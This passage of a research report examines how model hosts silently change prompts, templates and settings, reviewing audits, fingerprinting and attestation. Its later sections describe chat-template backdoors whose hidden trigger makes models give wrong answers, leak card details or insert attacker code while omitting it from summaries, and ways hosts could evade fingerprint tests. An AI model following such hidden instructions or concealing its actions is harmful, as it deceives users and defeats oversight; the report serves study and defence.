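xAI may not have named the right lines. Over the preceding holiday weekend, it had added a different instruction to its public prompt, telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The antisemitic posts followed this change (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI removed the instruction on July 8, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The later explanation, as Engadget quotes it, doesn't mention this instruction or give figures from the tests. Both changes could have contributed.

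A test by The New York Times comes closer to a controlled comparison. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that the newspaper asked Grok 41 political questions through its API, each time with a system prompt that xAI had used on a different date. With the July 11 prompt, the answers were further to the right than before on more than half the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. A business version that runs without these prompts gave more neutral answers.

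Because the reporters changed only the prompt, their test shows that stored text alone can shift a model's politics. But they measured political slant, which is very different from praise for Hitler, and they did not recreate the threads of hostile posts that Grok was replying to. The evidence that the July prompt caused Grok's replies still comes mainly from xAI's own tests. The experiments on refusals, in which a single paragraph of instructions changed the rate of harmful answers about tenfold, also make this explanation plausible.

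xAI brought back an earlier prompt on July 15 that again permitted "politically incorrect" answers. The Decoder mentions no second outburst, which is weak evidence that this permission was not enough to cause the first one.

### The same symptom from different weights

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and fueled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the change to training. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Because the update changed the weights but not the name GPT-4o, a customer might have suspected a new system prompt instead.

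From the outside, the fault in OpenAI's chatbot looked a lot like Grok's in July. Both chatbots' behavior changed within a day or two while their names stayed the same, and both went along with the user's mood. xAI could fix Grok by removing some lines of text, while OpenAI had to restore an earlier set of weights, which took about 24 hours.

If editing the prompt improves a model's behavior, that doesn't prove the prompt was at fault. OpenAI first responded, late on Sunday, April 27, by editing the system prompt, because this was the quickest way to reduce the harm while it prepared to restore the old model.

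OpenAI's tests failed for a different reason than Anthropic's. The effect was large enough to measure, but none of OpenAI's pre-release checks tested for sycophancy. Its general evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers felt it was slightly off.

### What the companies leave out

Companies decide when and how much to publish about a fault, and early notices can apparently understate or overstate the problem. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on its status page, reported on September 9 that a routing bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests and had been resolved. Anthropic didn't disclose the 16% figure until September 17. By its later account, the fix didn't reach all of its own platform until September 16, or Bedrock until September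 18. The September 9 notice also listed Sonnet 4 among the models affected by the compiler fault, but engineers later couldn't reproduce the fault on that model.

The full accounts also have gaps. Anthropic gives the share of requests that its routing error affected but not how much worse the answers were, so outsiders can't calculate the total harm. It gives neither figure for the other two faults of 2025. The April 2026 account doesn't cover a complaint from users, reported by InfoQ, that Claude Code hands some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expect, and that they can see this only in detailed logs.

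Another user claimed that the length instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had withdrawn them. InfoQ treats this as confirmed, but the user quotes the phrase "short and concise", which doesn't match the limits of 25 and 100 words. Anthropic may have removed the limits and kept a milder request for brevity.

Motives are even harder to check. Anthropic says in both accounts that it never intentionally degrades its models, and it says it deleted old reasoning to make sessions resume faster and cost users less. One commenter suspected that the real aim was to cut Anthropic's own costs, and users would have seen the same bug in either case. Fortune (2026) reports that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses to their complaints. The dates partly support them, since the lower default had been in place since March 4, but Anthropic's early tests may really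 have failed to reproduce the problem.

Most later disclosures from 2026 give much less detail. Editor J's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (2026) reports that in May the head of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, acknowledged that two bugs had made GPT-5.5 worse in Codex for 48 hours. On October 27, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) opened with a notice that the company was investigating a potential issue in three parts of its API, but the notice didn't give a cause. A notice like this confirms to customers that something is wrong but doesn't help them tell a faulty setting from a faulty model.

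Configuration errors that stop a service get a quicker response than errors that leave it running. On July 25, 2026, an incompatible configuration update disrupted logins and conversations at OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) reports that the two periods of errors lasted 51 and 34 minutes and that all services had recovered within three hours of the first failure. Anthropic's misconfigured TPU servers kept returning well-formed answers, and that fault lasted eight days.

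Both companies have tried to make quiet faults easier to notice by having employees use the same version as customers. Anthropic promised to move more of its staff to the public build of Claude Code. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, which covers an investigation into complaints that Codex had gotten worse, describes moving all internal use to the setup outside customers had. This helps with faults that affect most users, but a few thousand employees may never encounter a fault that depends on an unusual setting.

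Customers mostly have to guess what causes the faults they see. In *GPT-5.6 High/Very High now feels like performative reasoning rather than deep reasoning*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user lists problems with reasoning, files and delayed requests, then says they cannot know "whether these issues share a cause". OpenAI's configuration identifiers, which the next section covers, give customers only partial information.

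The published cases can't show how often hosts make such mistakes. Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI explained these faults after many people had complained in public, and each has millions of users who might notice a problem. A small company that hosts an open-weight model with the wrong template may get a few complaints, or none if its customers assume the model is not very good.

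## Measurements of live model services

Outsiders who can't inspect a hosting company's files can still test its endpoint by sending thousands of requests and comparing the replies with those from a copy of the model they trust. Four audits between 2024 and 2026 found discrepancies in 29% to 46% of the cases they examined. These percentages are the best available evidence on how often live services differ from the model they advertise, but they can't be generalized to the whole market because none of the audits picked its cases at random and each counted something different.

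### Model equality testing

Comparing single answers doesn't work, because a model that samples at random answers the same prompt differently each time. In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin proposed comparing whole collections of answers, which they call *model equality testing*. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, reran the test and describe its usual settings:

1. The auditor chooses 25 prompts, which are passages from Wikipedia in five languages for the model to continue.
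2. A reference copy, which the auditor runs from the published weights, writes 50 continuations of each prompt, and so does the endpoint. Both use a temperature of 1.0 and stop after 50 tokens.
3. The auditor calculates the distance between the two collections.
4. A program mixes the answers to each prompt, deals them into two random groups and recalculates the distance, 500 times in all. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the endpoint differs from the reference.

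The distance depends on how similar pairs of answers are. Let $k$ be the share of character positions at which two answers match, $x$ and $x'$ two answers from the reference, and $y$ and $y'$ two from the endpoint. With a bar for the average over all pairs, the squared distance is

$$D^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}.$$

Suppose a prompt allows only "yes" or "no", which share no letter at any position. If the reference answers "yes" 70% of the time and the endpoint 50%, two reference answers match with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, two endpoint answers with probability 0.5, and one of each with probability 0.5. So $D^2$ is 0.08. With 50 answers from each side, about 7% of random shuffles produce a gap at least this large, so this prompt alone would not justify an alarm. If 25 prompts all showed such a gap, it would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

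Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the reference. At a 5% threshold, the test would be expected to flag one or two endpoints even if all 31 were faithful, so chance can't explain most of the 11. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) summarizes the result as a third of endpoints deviating from the reference weights. That wording is too specific, because the test compares answers and can't show that the weights differed.

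### What sets off an alarm

Wang and colleagues checked how the test responds to known changes. They also built their own test, which offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to send an email, and records which one it picks. A model's choices among such tools follow a stable pattern. The table shows how often each test reported a change.

| What the researchers changed | Alarms from comparing text | Alarms from comparing tool choices |
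|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 of 36 models | 0 of 36 |
| added a system prompt of one space | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| added a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| added a safety instruction | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| compressed the weights to 8 bits | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| compressed the weights to 4 bits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| used a different model | 630 of 630 pairs | 630 of 630 |

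Wang and colleagues count the alarms about system prompts as false because they want to catch hosts that substitute another model. These alarms are correct for someone looking for silent changes, since the host did change what the model reads. In these small samples, a single space in the system prompt was easier to detect than 8-bit compression of all the weights.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found a similar order using only one answer per prompt from the endpoint. Their method generates 100 answers to the same prompt with the reference copy, then ranks all 101 by how predictable their words are to the reference copy. If the endpoint serves the same model in the same way, its answer is equally likely to take any position in the ranking, so its positions over 100 prompts should be spread evenly. The alarm rate, averaged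 as the share of altered requests rose from none to all, was 0.86 to 0.90 for a hidden prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules, 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit compression, and 0.05 to 0.13 for 8-bit compression. The method also detected changes to the temperature and top_p.

How often a change triggers an alarm is a poor guide to the size of the change. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports audits in which four recent models picked letters, numbers or colors from short lists under 26 altered configurations. Changes classed as minor, such as a neutral system prompt or a lower token limit, triggered alarms in at most 31% of audits of Claude Sonnet 5.5 but often did so in audits of the other three models. An instruction to answer in JSON and similar changes each triggered alarms in at least 99% of audits of DeepSeek Flash. Yet some changes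 classed as large never triggered an alarm for either Claude or DeepSeek.

### Audits of commercial endpoints

Later audits also found many discrepancies. One, *Real Money, Fake Models* by Yage Zhang and colleagues (2026), covers unofficial resellers of leading models, and Wang and colleagues summarize its results. Wang and colleagues' own audit and Bruckner's used OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to many hosts.

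| Audit | Cases | Discrepancies | What counted as a discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31 Llama endpoints | 11 (35%) | text differs from a reference copy's |
| Yage Zhang and colleagues | 24 endpoints from three resellers | 11 (46%) | answers don't fit the advertised model |
| Wang and colleagues | 75 endpoints on OpenRouter | 33 (44%) | prompt length differs from the official template's |
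| Bruckner | 34 pairs of hosts serving the same model | 10 (29%) | one-word answers unusually far apart |

The resellers' failures included model substitution, such as serving the small model GLM-4-9B in place of GPT-5. Substitution changes the weights, so the 46% figure is weak evidence about the effects of templates and settings.

Wang and colleagues' count of 33 is the most direct evidence about templates. Hosts report how many tokens each prompt contained, because customers pay by the token. The researchers applied the official template and tokenizer to the same messages, left out text that templates insert automatically, such as today's date, and compared their token counts with the hosts'. A mismatch suggests the host sent the model different text. OpenRouter listed 358 endpoints at the time. The researchers could work out the expected length for only 84, and scanned the 75 of these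 that were open-weight chat models.

Many of the differences may be harmless. Nine endpoints consistently reported extra tokens. Llama 3.2 3B had 25, three others had 12, 7 and 6, and the remaining five had one each. Twenty-five tokens are enough for a short hidden instruction, while a single extra token could be a duplicate beginning-of-text marker. Other endpoints reported fewer tokens than expected, or totals that varied between identical calls, which could happen if OpenRouter spread the calls over several hosts. The check would also miss any change that left the length the same. The 44% is therefore a rough measure of how often the model's input differed, and it doesn't show how often the answers did.

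The researchers also compared the answers from nine OpenRouter endpoints with those of a local copy. The text comparison flagged eight endpoints, all five where they had found extra tokens and three of the four where they had not. The tool-choice comparison flagged only two. A changed template could explain why an endpoint's text differs while its tool choices stay the same, but so could compression, which produced the same pattern in one of the 4-bit models in the controlled test.

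Bruckner's audit was much cheaper, costing $34.44 for 326,047 responses. Bruckner asked 165 models for a random number, color, animal or similar word in four languages. Models strongly and consistently favor certain answers to such questions. In the example Bruckner plots, Qwen3-Max picked 42 every time it was asked for a number from 1 to 100. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical distance was 0.14 between two samples from one deployment, 0.23 between two hosts of the same model, and 0.46 between different models.

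Ten of the 34 pairs of hosts serving the same model were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Because the other 95% of pairs of different models also exceeded that threshold, Bruckner overstates the result in saying that these ten differ more than two distinct models typically do. That description does fit the most distant pair, two hosts of Llama 3.2 3B that were 0.72 apart. GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure and on OpenAI's own service were 0.39 apart. Bruckner mentions updated weights, approved compression and caching as innocent explanations.

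The same data contain a clearer case of an ignored setting. Every request included a setting to switch off the model's written reasoning, but 2,486 responses (0.76%), from 14 combinations of model and host, contained reasoning anyway. In the DeepSeek experiments described earlier, the same switch greatly changed how often models refused harmful requests.

Zhu and colleagues also tested four commercial deployments, repeating each test 500 times. The last row covers the same three models on a different graphics chip in the researchers' own laboratory.

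| Model and host | Alarms from the ranking test | Alarms from comparing text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Nebius | 96% | 94% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Novita | 99% | more than 99% |
| Mistral 7B, Hugging Face | 19% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Nebius | 31% | 43% |
| all three models, another chip | 6% to 9% | 8% to 14% |

The two Llama deployments clearly differed from the reference. The alarm about Mistral had a trivial cause. Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position, so almost nothing matched. When the researchers restored the space, the alarm rate fell from 100% to 21%. Some of Gao and colleagues' 11 alarms could have had an equally minor cause.

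None of these audits measured refusals. The text comparisons also stop after 30 or 50 tokens, so they would probably miss a faulty stop list that affects only longer answers.

### Moonshot's tests of Kimi providers

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* is the test that exposed vLLM's problems with Kimi K2. It sends each provider 4,000 requests that offer the model tools, and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service. It counts how many of a provider's tool calls are valid, meaning that they have the required fields in the required form. It also measures whether the provider's model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's does. If $B$ is the number of requests on which both call a tool, and $P$ and $M$ are the totals for the provider and for Moonshot, the agreement score is

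$$F_1 = \frac{2B}{P+M}.$$

The table shows some of the November 15, 2025 results for the September version of Kimi K2. The vLLM row is for the serving engine, not a hosting company.

| Service | Tool calls | Valid calls | Share valid | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% | reference |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 1,453 | 100% | at least 80% |
| Chutes | 1,271 | 1,229 | 97% | at least 80% |
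| vLLM | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76% | at least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 911 | 72% | at least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% | 70% |
| Nebius | 644 | 544 | 84% | 51% |

Moonshot accepts an agreement score of 80% because its own service, which samples at random, averaged only 84% in repeated runs. Of the 14 outside services, only Groq and Nebius scored below 80%. Nebius's score implies that its copy of the model called a tool on only about 485 of the 1,274 requests where Moonshot's copy did. The faulty prompt in vLLM, described earlier, also made the model call too few tools, but the results don't show whether Nebius had the same problem.

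Six of the 14 services, including vLLM, had between 72% and 76% valid calls, and the other eight had at least 84%. The vLLM figures are for the repaired version, which had a correct template but couldn't block calls to unavailable tools. The other five services in the lower group may have had the same gap. If so, the largest group of poor results came from missing serving code rather than a wrong file. Moonshot first advises hosts to check that they are using the corrected versions of the model's files. It also recommends that they add software to enforce the required form.

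For a newer model, Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot set the acceptable agreement at 73%, and two of 13 outside services fell below it. One of them, Chutes, called a tool on 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, while Moonshot's service did so on 1,958. Chutes's agreement score of 68% implies that it called a tool on nearly all the requests where Moonshot's service did, plus about 1,700 others. A setting that forces the model to use a tool would have this effect, though other faults might too. A service's results for one model also didn't predict its results for another. DeepInfra's tool calls were 100% valid with the September model and 87% valid with K2 Thinking.

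Moonshot AI has since added more tests, and its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which accompanied Kimi K2.6, lists six. A provider must first pass a test that checks whether it enforces the required sampling settings. Two of the remaining tests cover image handling, and two cover tool calls and programming. The other uses mathematics problems that require very long answers, and is meant to expose faults in memory handling and compression that short tests miss. The tests take about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each.

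Moonshot built this newer set of tests after users reported strange benchmark scores for K2 Thinking. It found that "a significant portion" of the cases came from misused sampling settings. Evidence about causes from a company able to investigate them is rare, but Moonshot doesn't give the number of cases or the share. It then changed its own service to require a temperature of 1.0 and a top_p of 0.95 when the model reasons. This suggests that some of the wrong values came from the people running the benchmarks rather than the hosts. Moonshot sells access to Kimi and so competes with the providers it ranks, but it has published half of the test requests so that others can repeat the comparison.

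### Context length and protocol support

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that hosts of the same open-weight model allowed different maximum text lengths, which restrict what a customer can send, but it doesn't publish the limits. The paper uses data from late 2025 collected by AI Ping, a service that routes requests among hosts and employs several of the researchers. A host that cuts an overlong document short, instead of returning a visible error, could give a fluent answer based on only part of the document.

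Hosts also differ in the request formats they accept. In tests of 18 providers, an average of 12.2 per model supported OpenAI's format and 3.6 supported Anthropic's. Support for Anthropic's format was highest for Kimi K2 Thinking, at 50%, compared with 14% for one of the Qwen3 models. An unsupported format usually causes an error, so these differences mostly affect convenience rather than silently changing the model's behavior.

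### OpenAI's configuration identifiers

If a host reported its configuration, its customers would not have to work out much of this themselves. OpenAI attaches a system_fingerprint identifier to responses from one of its older interfaces, and has advised developers to treat a new value as a sign that the system has changed. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 of these identifiers between March 11 and May 10, 2026, or 11,600 for each of six model names. They always sent the same prompt from the same account, with a temperature of 0 and a fixed seed, so nothing on their side could have changed the identifier.

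| Model name | Share of the most common identifier | Distinct identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Four of these names include a date, and customers choose them to get a version that doesn't change. Yet even the steadiest had 37 identifiers. The chance that two randomly chosen responses have the same identifier is at most the fraction of responses with the most common one. So even for the steadiest name, a developer who followed OpenAI's advice would see an apparent change in at least 81% of random pairs of responses, and would soon learn to ignore such changes.

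A new identifier shows that something in the configuration changed, but not necessarily the model's behavior. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the identifier covers, and moving a request to another group of servers might be enough to change it. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that evaluators can't rely on these names to refer to a fixed system. Their data support that conclusion as far as verification goes, since an outsider can't tell which changes matter. But they didn't compare the answers that came with different identifiers, so the table doesn't show that the system's behavior was unstable.

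Other evidence suggests that many of the changes make little difference. Wang and colleagues took two samples of tool choices from each of nine OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, and found no significant difference between the two samples for any model. If GPT-4o's identifiers were rotating at the time, as they probably were, the rotation didn't noticeably affect which tools it picked. A better study would group a large number of answers by identifier and test whether the groups differ.

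### Finding the cause from outside

Miao and colleagues say a test of this kind can't determine whether a discrepancy comes from a different model or from another change in how the host serves the model. One space in a system prompt, a lost space in the output, a different temperature, 4-bit weights or a substitute model can each make the test report a discrepancy.

An auditor can narrow down the possible causes with further measurements. An unexpected prompt length suggests that the template or a hidden instruction is responsible. If a difference disappears when the auditor sets the sampling values explicitly, the host's defaults probably caused it. Where a host offers a plain completion interface, the auditor can apply the official template and send the finished text, as the vLLM engineer did with Kimi K2. If the problem remains with the right text and settings, compression, faulty code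 or a different model becomes more likely. None of the audits in the table completed all these steps for every endpoint, so their results can't be broken down by cause.

The result of a test also depends on the reference used. Closed models have no public weights, so an auditor has to compare a reseller with the developer's own service, which may also have changed. For an open model, the auditor's copy uses a particular version of the template and sampling defaults. If the developer corrected the template last month and the auditor still has the old one, the test may flag a host that is serving the model correctly.

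### Attestation

Ristea and Mavroudis consider two ways of giving a model name a fixed meaning. One is *hardware attestation*, which uses a protected area of a processor whose contents the host can't alter without being detected. The host loads the weights and the serving configuration into this area when it starts the service. The processor produces a signed report that identifies exactly what was loaded, and the service signs every answer with a key tied to that report. A customer can then check, without seeing the weights, that an answer came from the configuration an auditor examined.

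This would detect a changed template as reliably as changed weights if the report covers both. A report on the weights alone would miss almost every change described so far. Ristea and Mavroudis also discuss cryptographic proofs that a host used a particular model, which would likewise need to cover both the template and the weights.

Attestation has a drawback similar to that of OpenAI's identifiers, because any change to the configuration produces a new report, even if it doesn't affect the answers. If each of gpt-4.1's 223 identifiers stood for a different configuration, an auditor would have had to approve 223 reports in two months. Separate entries for the template, tokenizer, settings, weights and serving code would help, because the auditor could immediately see which part had changed and approve a routine software update without re-examining the rest.

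Attestation requires the host's cooperation, and a host that controls the whole attestation system could still cheat. In May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis wrote that AI systems didn't yet have the infrastructure to manage the keys, and that commercial use would take considerable engineering.

### Behavioral fingerprints

A *behavioral fingerprint* is a record of how a model tends to answer a fixed set of questions. It requires no cooperation from the host. Miao and colleagues estimate that an audit of 250 requests costs $0.003 to $0.048, after a one-time cost of $0.06 to $0.96 to record the reference. With that many requests, their test distinguished all 16 models in the study.

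Fingerprinting errors add up when an auditor checks many endpoints. Bruckner's full set of questions wrongly flagged 7.3% of faithful endpoints and missed 7.3% of substituted models. If 100 of 1,000 endpoints served the wrong model, an auditor would catch about 93 of them and wrongly flag about 66 faithful ones, so roughly four in ten alarms would be false. A changed template or temperature usually alters the answers less than a different model does, so the test would miss more of these changes.

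A dishonest host could also recognize the test questions and handle them differently from other requests. Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to imitate a larger one's tool choices. The small model passed on the questions it had trained on but failed on new ones, which supports Ristea and Mavroudis's suggestion to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. Mixing models is harder to counter. When a host sent half of the requests to the real GPT-4o and half to a cheaper model, the tool-choice test no longer detected the substitution.

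Most of these fingerprints are meant to identify the model, so their designers try to make them insensitive to prompts and settings. Comparing output text is better for detecting a changed template because it is sensitive to small changes in the prompt, although it also picks up harmless ones. A customer can record an endpoint's answers on the day of a safety evaluation and repeat the requests every week. If the comparison detects a change, the evaluation may no longer apply, and the customer can rerun the harmful requests to find out whether the refusal rate has changed.

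## Deliberate tampering and searches for it in public repositories

Most of the faults described so far were accidents. Someone who wants a model to misbehave can edit the same files on purpose and choose when the change takes effect, so that ordinary testing doesn't reveal it. This has worked on many models in experiments. The largest published search of public files found no malicious template. A separate survey found ordinary defects in about half of the tokenizer configurations it checked.

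### A template with a hidden condition

Fogel and colleagues studied an attacker who publishes a copy of a popular model with unchanged weights and an altered chat template. The template adds a hidden instruction to the system prompt only if the user's message contains a certain phrase, which the attacker picks because ordinary users are likely to type it. A feature that stays inactive until such a trigger appears is called a *backdoor*.

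If $T$ is the original template and $T'$ the altered one, then $T'(m) = T(m)$ for every conversation $m$ without the trigger. The network receives the same text as before, so its answers to these conversations cannot reveal the backdoor.

The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions under four conditions, with the original or the altered template and with or without the trigger phrase. The hidden instruction was to give plausible wrong answers. Average accuracy was 90% with the original template and no trigger, and 15% with the altered template and the trigger. In the other two conditions, accuracy changed by only 1.7 percentage points on average. Some of that change came from the trigger phrase itself, which slightly changes the question. For Qwen2.5 7B, adding the phrase with the original template raised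 accuracy from 92.2% to 94.6%, while using the altered template without the phrase left it at 92.2%.

Larger models followed the hidden instruction more consistently within most families. The table shows how accurate four groups of models were when triggered, from the smallest model to the largest.

| Models | Sizes in billions of parameters | Accuracy when triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1, 3, 8, 70 | 19.2%, 10.2%, 7.2%, 0.2% |
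| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 11.0%, 5.2%, 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3, 7, 72 | 17.2%, 9.8%, 2.0% |
| Qwen3 | 4, 8 | 67.6%, 29.6% |

Fogel and colleagues suggest that the better a model follows instructions, the easier it is to exploit, but acknowledge that they haven't shown a causal link. None of the 18 models is from 2026. Newer models follow instructions better, but they may also be more likely to object to deceiving a user, so it isn't clear whether they would be easier or harder to exploit.

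In another version of the attack, the hidden instruction was to include a link chosen by the attacker. The models did so in about 90% of triggered answers when the link was visible, 81% when it was hidden in the formatting, and 67% when the model had to encode it. Without the trigger, no model produced the link.

Only three of the 18 models ran on all four serving engines mentioned in the paper's summary (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang). In those 12 combinations, accuracy was between 2% and 10% when the backdoor was triggered. The engine makes little difference because each one applies whatever template is in the file. An operator who gives the engine a trusted template at startup would avoid the backdoor.

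Two of the four authors work for Pillar Security, which sells security products for AI systems and benefits if companies worry about this kind of attack. The other two work for Fujitsu's research arm. The team released its code and raw results, so others can repeat the experiments.

Testing a model's answers is unlikely to expose such a backdoor. If one in 10,000 requests contains the trigger, a benchmark of 1,000 requests has about a 10% chance of including it. Even then, the only sign would probably be a single wrong answer.

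### Backdoors in agents

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it takes actions. In one demonstration, Fogel and colleagues had a web-browsing agent buy two items from a mock store with made-up card details. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the card details to a server the researchers controlled, then completed the purchase as usual. In three trials where the task never reached the checkout, it sent nothing. In another demonstration, a coding agent working on a web application added a line that loaded the attacker's code in visitors' browsers, and didn't mention the line in its summary of the work.

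The researchers ran only a few of these trials and designed them to succeed. They also ran 3,868 trials on two standard sets of agent tasks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. The table shows how often the agent did what the attacker wanted.

| Model | AgentDojo, triggered | Agent Security Bench, triggered | Agent Security Bench, original template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B | 61% | 83% | 2% |
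| gpt-oss-20b | 69% | 34% | 17% |
| Qwen3 8B | 19% | 16% | 6% |

On AgentDojo, the rate without the trigger was at most 0.8%. Qwen3's low rates are not very reassuring, because it rarely refused the hidden instruction outright. In 46% of the AgentDojo runs where the attack failed, its reasoning never mentioned the instruction. In another 28%, it ran out of tokens before acting, so a higher token limit might make the attack more successful.

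According to the paper, the backdoors got past every defense in the two benchmarks. This is a slight exaggeration, since one defense cut Mistral's rate on Agent Security Bench from 83% to 36%, but with that defense the agent also failed every ordinary task. These defenses mainly target text from outside, such as web pages and emails, while an instruction from the template arrives with the system prompt.

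None of the attacks aimed to weaken refusals, but the researchers also wrote templates meant to make models safer. Seven models each received 100 *jailbreaks*, requests worded to get around a model's safety training. On average, the models refused 61% of them with their usual setup, 67% with a safety prompt, 69% with a safety template and 73% with both. The results for single models are noisy, because with 100 requests, a gap of less than about 14 points could be due to chance. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, refused 73% with only the prompt, 70% with only the template and 63% with both. The averages still suggest that whoever writes the template can raise the refusal rate. Lowering it is probably no harder, given how much a single paragraph of instructions mattered in the earlier experiments on Llama 2.

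### An instruction in every request

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler design in *BadTemplate*. Their template adds the same instruction to every request and relies on the model to detect the trigger. The models sorted texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews or spam and ordinary messages. The instruction told them to choose a particular category whenever the text contained the trigger.

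With a one-word trigger, Llama 3.1 70B chose the attacker's category for more than 99% of triggered texts in three of the five tasks, and for 94% and 36% in the other two. Some of the texts really belonged to that category, so a model that ignored the instruction and sorted perfectly would still choose it for 50% of texts in a two-category task and 17% in the six-category one. Mistral Small chose it for 100% of film reviews but only 17% of texts in the six-category task, the same share as if the attack had no effect.

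Because the instruction is always in the prompt, it can also affect texts without the trigger. Mistral Small's accuracy on clean spam messages fell from 77% to 52%, about the same as guessing. For most other models, accuracy changed by a few points at most. The instruction also lengthens every prompt, so the token-count check from the audit of OpenRouter, which compares a prompt's length with the official template's, would detect it. That check would detect Fogel and colleagues' backdoor only when someone typed the trigger.

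The study also covers Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers treated these as closed models whose templates they couldn't change, so they put the same instruction in the system prompt instead. The attack succeeded at least 91% of the time in every task. This shows that the models obey such an instruction, but it doesn't show that anyone could tamper with the developers' own templates.

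### What scanners and an AI judge caught

Hugging Face scans every upload for known malware and for files that could run harmful code. The scans raised no warning when Fogel and colleagues uploaded several models with altered templates, which they later removed. Wang, Li and colleagues also report that the site's checks missed their templates. The scanners were working as intended, since an altered template contains no malware and uses only ordinary features of its templating language.

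Scanners can also miss altered stop tokens. In *gguf-eos-token-id-eog-stop-poc* (hacnho), a GGUF file lists an ordinary word as its stop token, which cuts answers short. The scanner ModelScan reports no issues with the file.

Fogel and colleagues told Hugging Face about the problem in June 2025. A week later, the company replied that this was not a vulnerability in its system, though it might consider it in future designs. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models at home, answered that users are responsible for deciding which models to trust. Neither company had promised a fix when the paper appeared in 2026.

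A language model can read a template and look for suspicious instructions. Wang, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o to do this for 40 altered templates, five times each. It flagged five of them at least once, and 15 of its 200 judgments were correct. Rejecting only templates flagged in at least three of the five checks would have caught three of the 40. GPT-4o never flagged an unaltered template.

This is a weak test of what an AI judge could do today, because GPT-4o is from 2024 and much stronger models are now available. The question probably affected the result too, because the judge had to decide whether a template contained *harmful* instructions, and an instruction to label some reviews as positive doesn't look harmful. It might work better to ask whether the template contains any rule about the content of users' messages, since a template has little reason to include one.

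Fogel and colleagues propose a scanner, based on a similar idea, that would look for templates that search the user's message for particular text and then add instructions. They say that it would have flagged both poisoned files from their evaluation, but that an attacker who expected it could disguise the template.

### Splunk's search of GGUF files

None of these experiments shows whether anyone has published a malicious template outside a research project. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* describes a search for one by Splunk, a maker of data-analysis software. In January 2026, Hugging Face listed 156,838 GGUF models, with about 219,000 files from more than 2,500 accounts. Hodgkinson's program read only about the first 20 megabytes of each file it checked, which hold the template and settings, so it didn't have to download gigabytes of weights.

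After the program removed duplicates and irrelevant entries, about 1,200 distinct records remained. Further grouping reduced these to about 50 templates worth inspecting. Hodgkinson mainly looked for repositories whose page showed one template while the file contained another, which could mean that someone was hiding something. The differences found were in style or structure, or adapted the template to another program. The separate templates for tools contained ordinary instructions, such as which output format to use. Hodgkinson found no malicious template and concluded that the attack is plausible but not currently in use.

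The search may not have covered every file. Hodgkinson reports 156,838 models but later refers to metadata from roughly 156,000 files. If the program read only that many files, it covered about 71% of them. The files in one repository usually differ only in how strongly they compress the weights, so they normally share a template, but an attacker could alter the template in just one file.

### 3,130 templates or about 50

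Fogel and colleagues made their count of 3,130 distinct templates three months after Splunk's search. The site's growth can't explain the gap between that count and Splunk's 50, because the later count covered only 15% more repositories than Splunk's list. It also covered eight times as many files, but extra compressed versions of the same model seldom add new templates.

The two numbers almost certainly measure different things. Fogel and colleagues don't describe their method, but a count of distinct templates normally treats two templates as different even if they differ by a single space. Splunk's 50 are the templates left for a person to read after automated grouping and filtering. ChatLint's developer ran tests on 786 templates, which also suggests that far more than 50 are in circulation.

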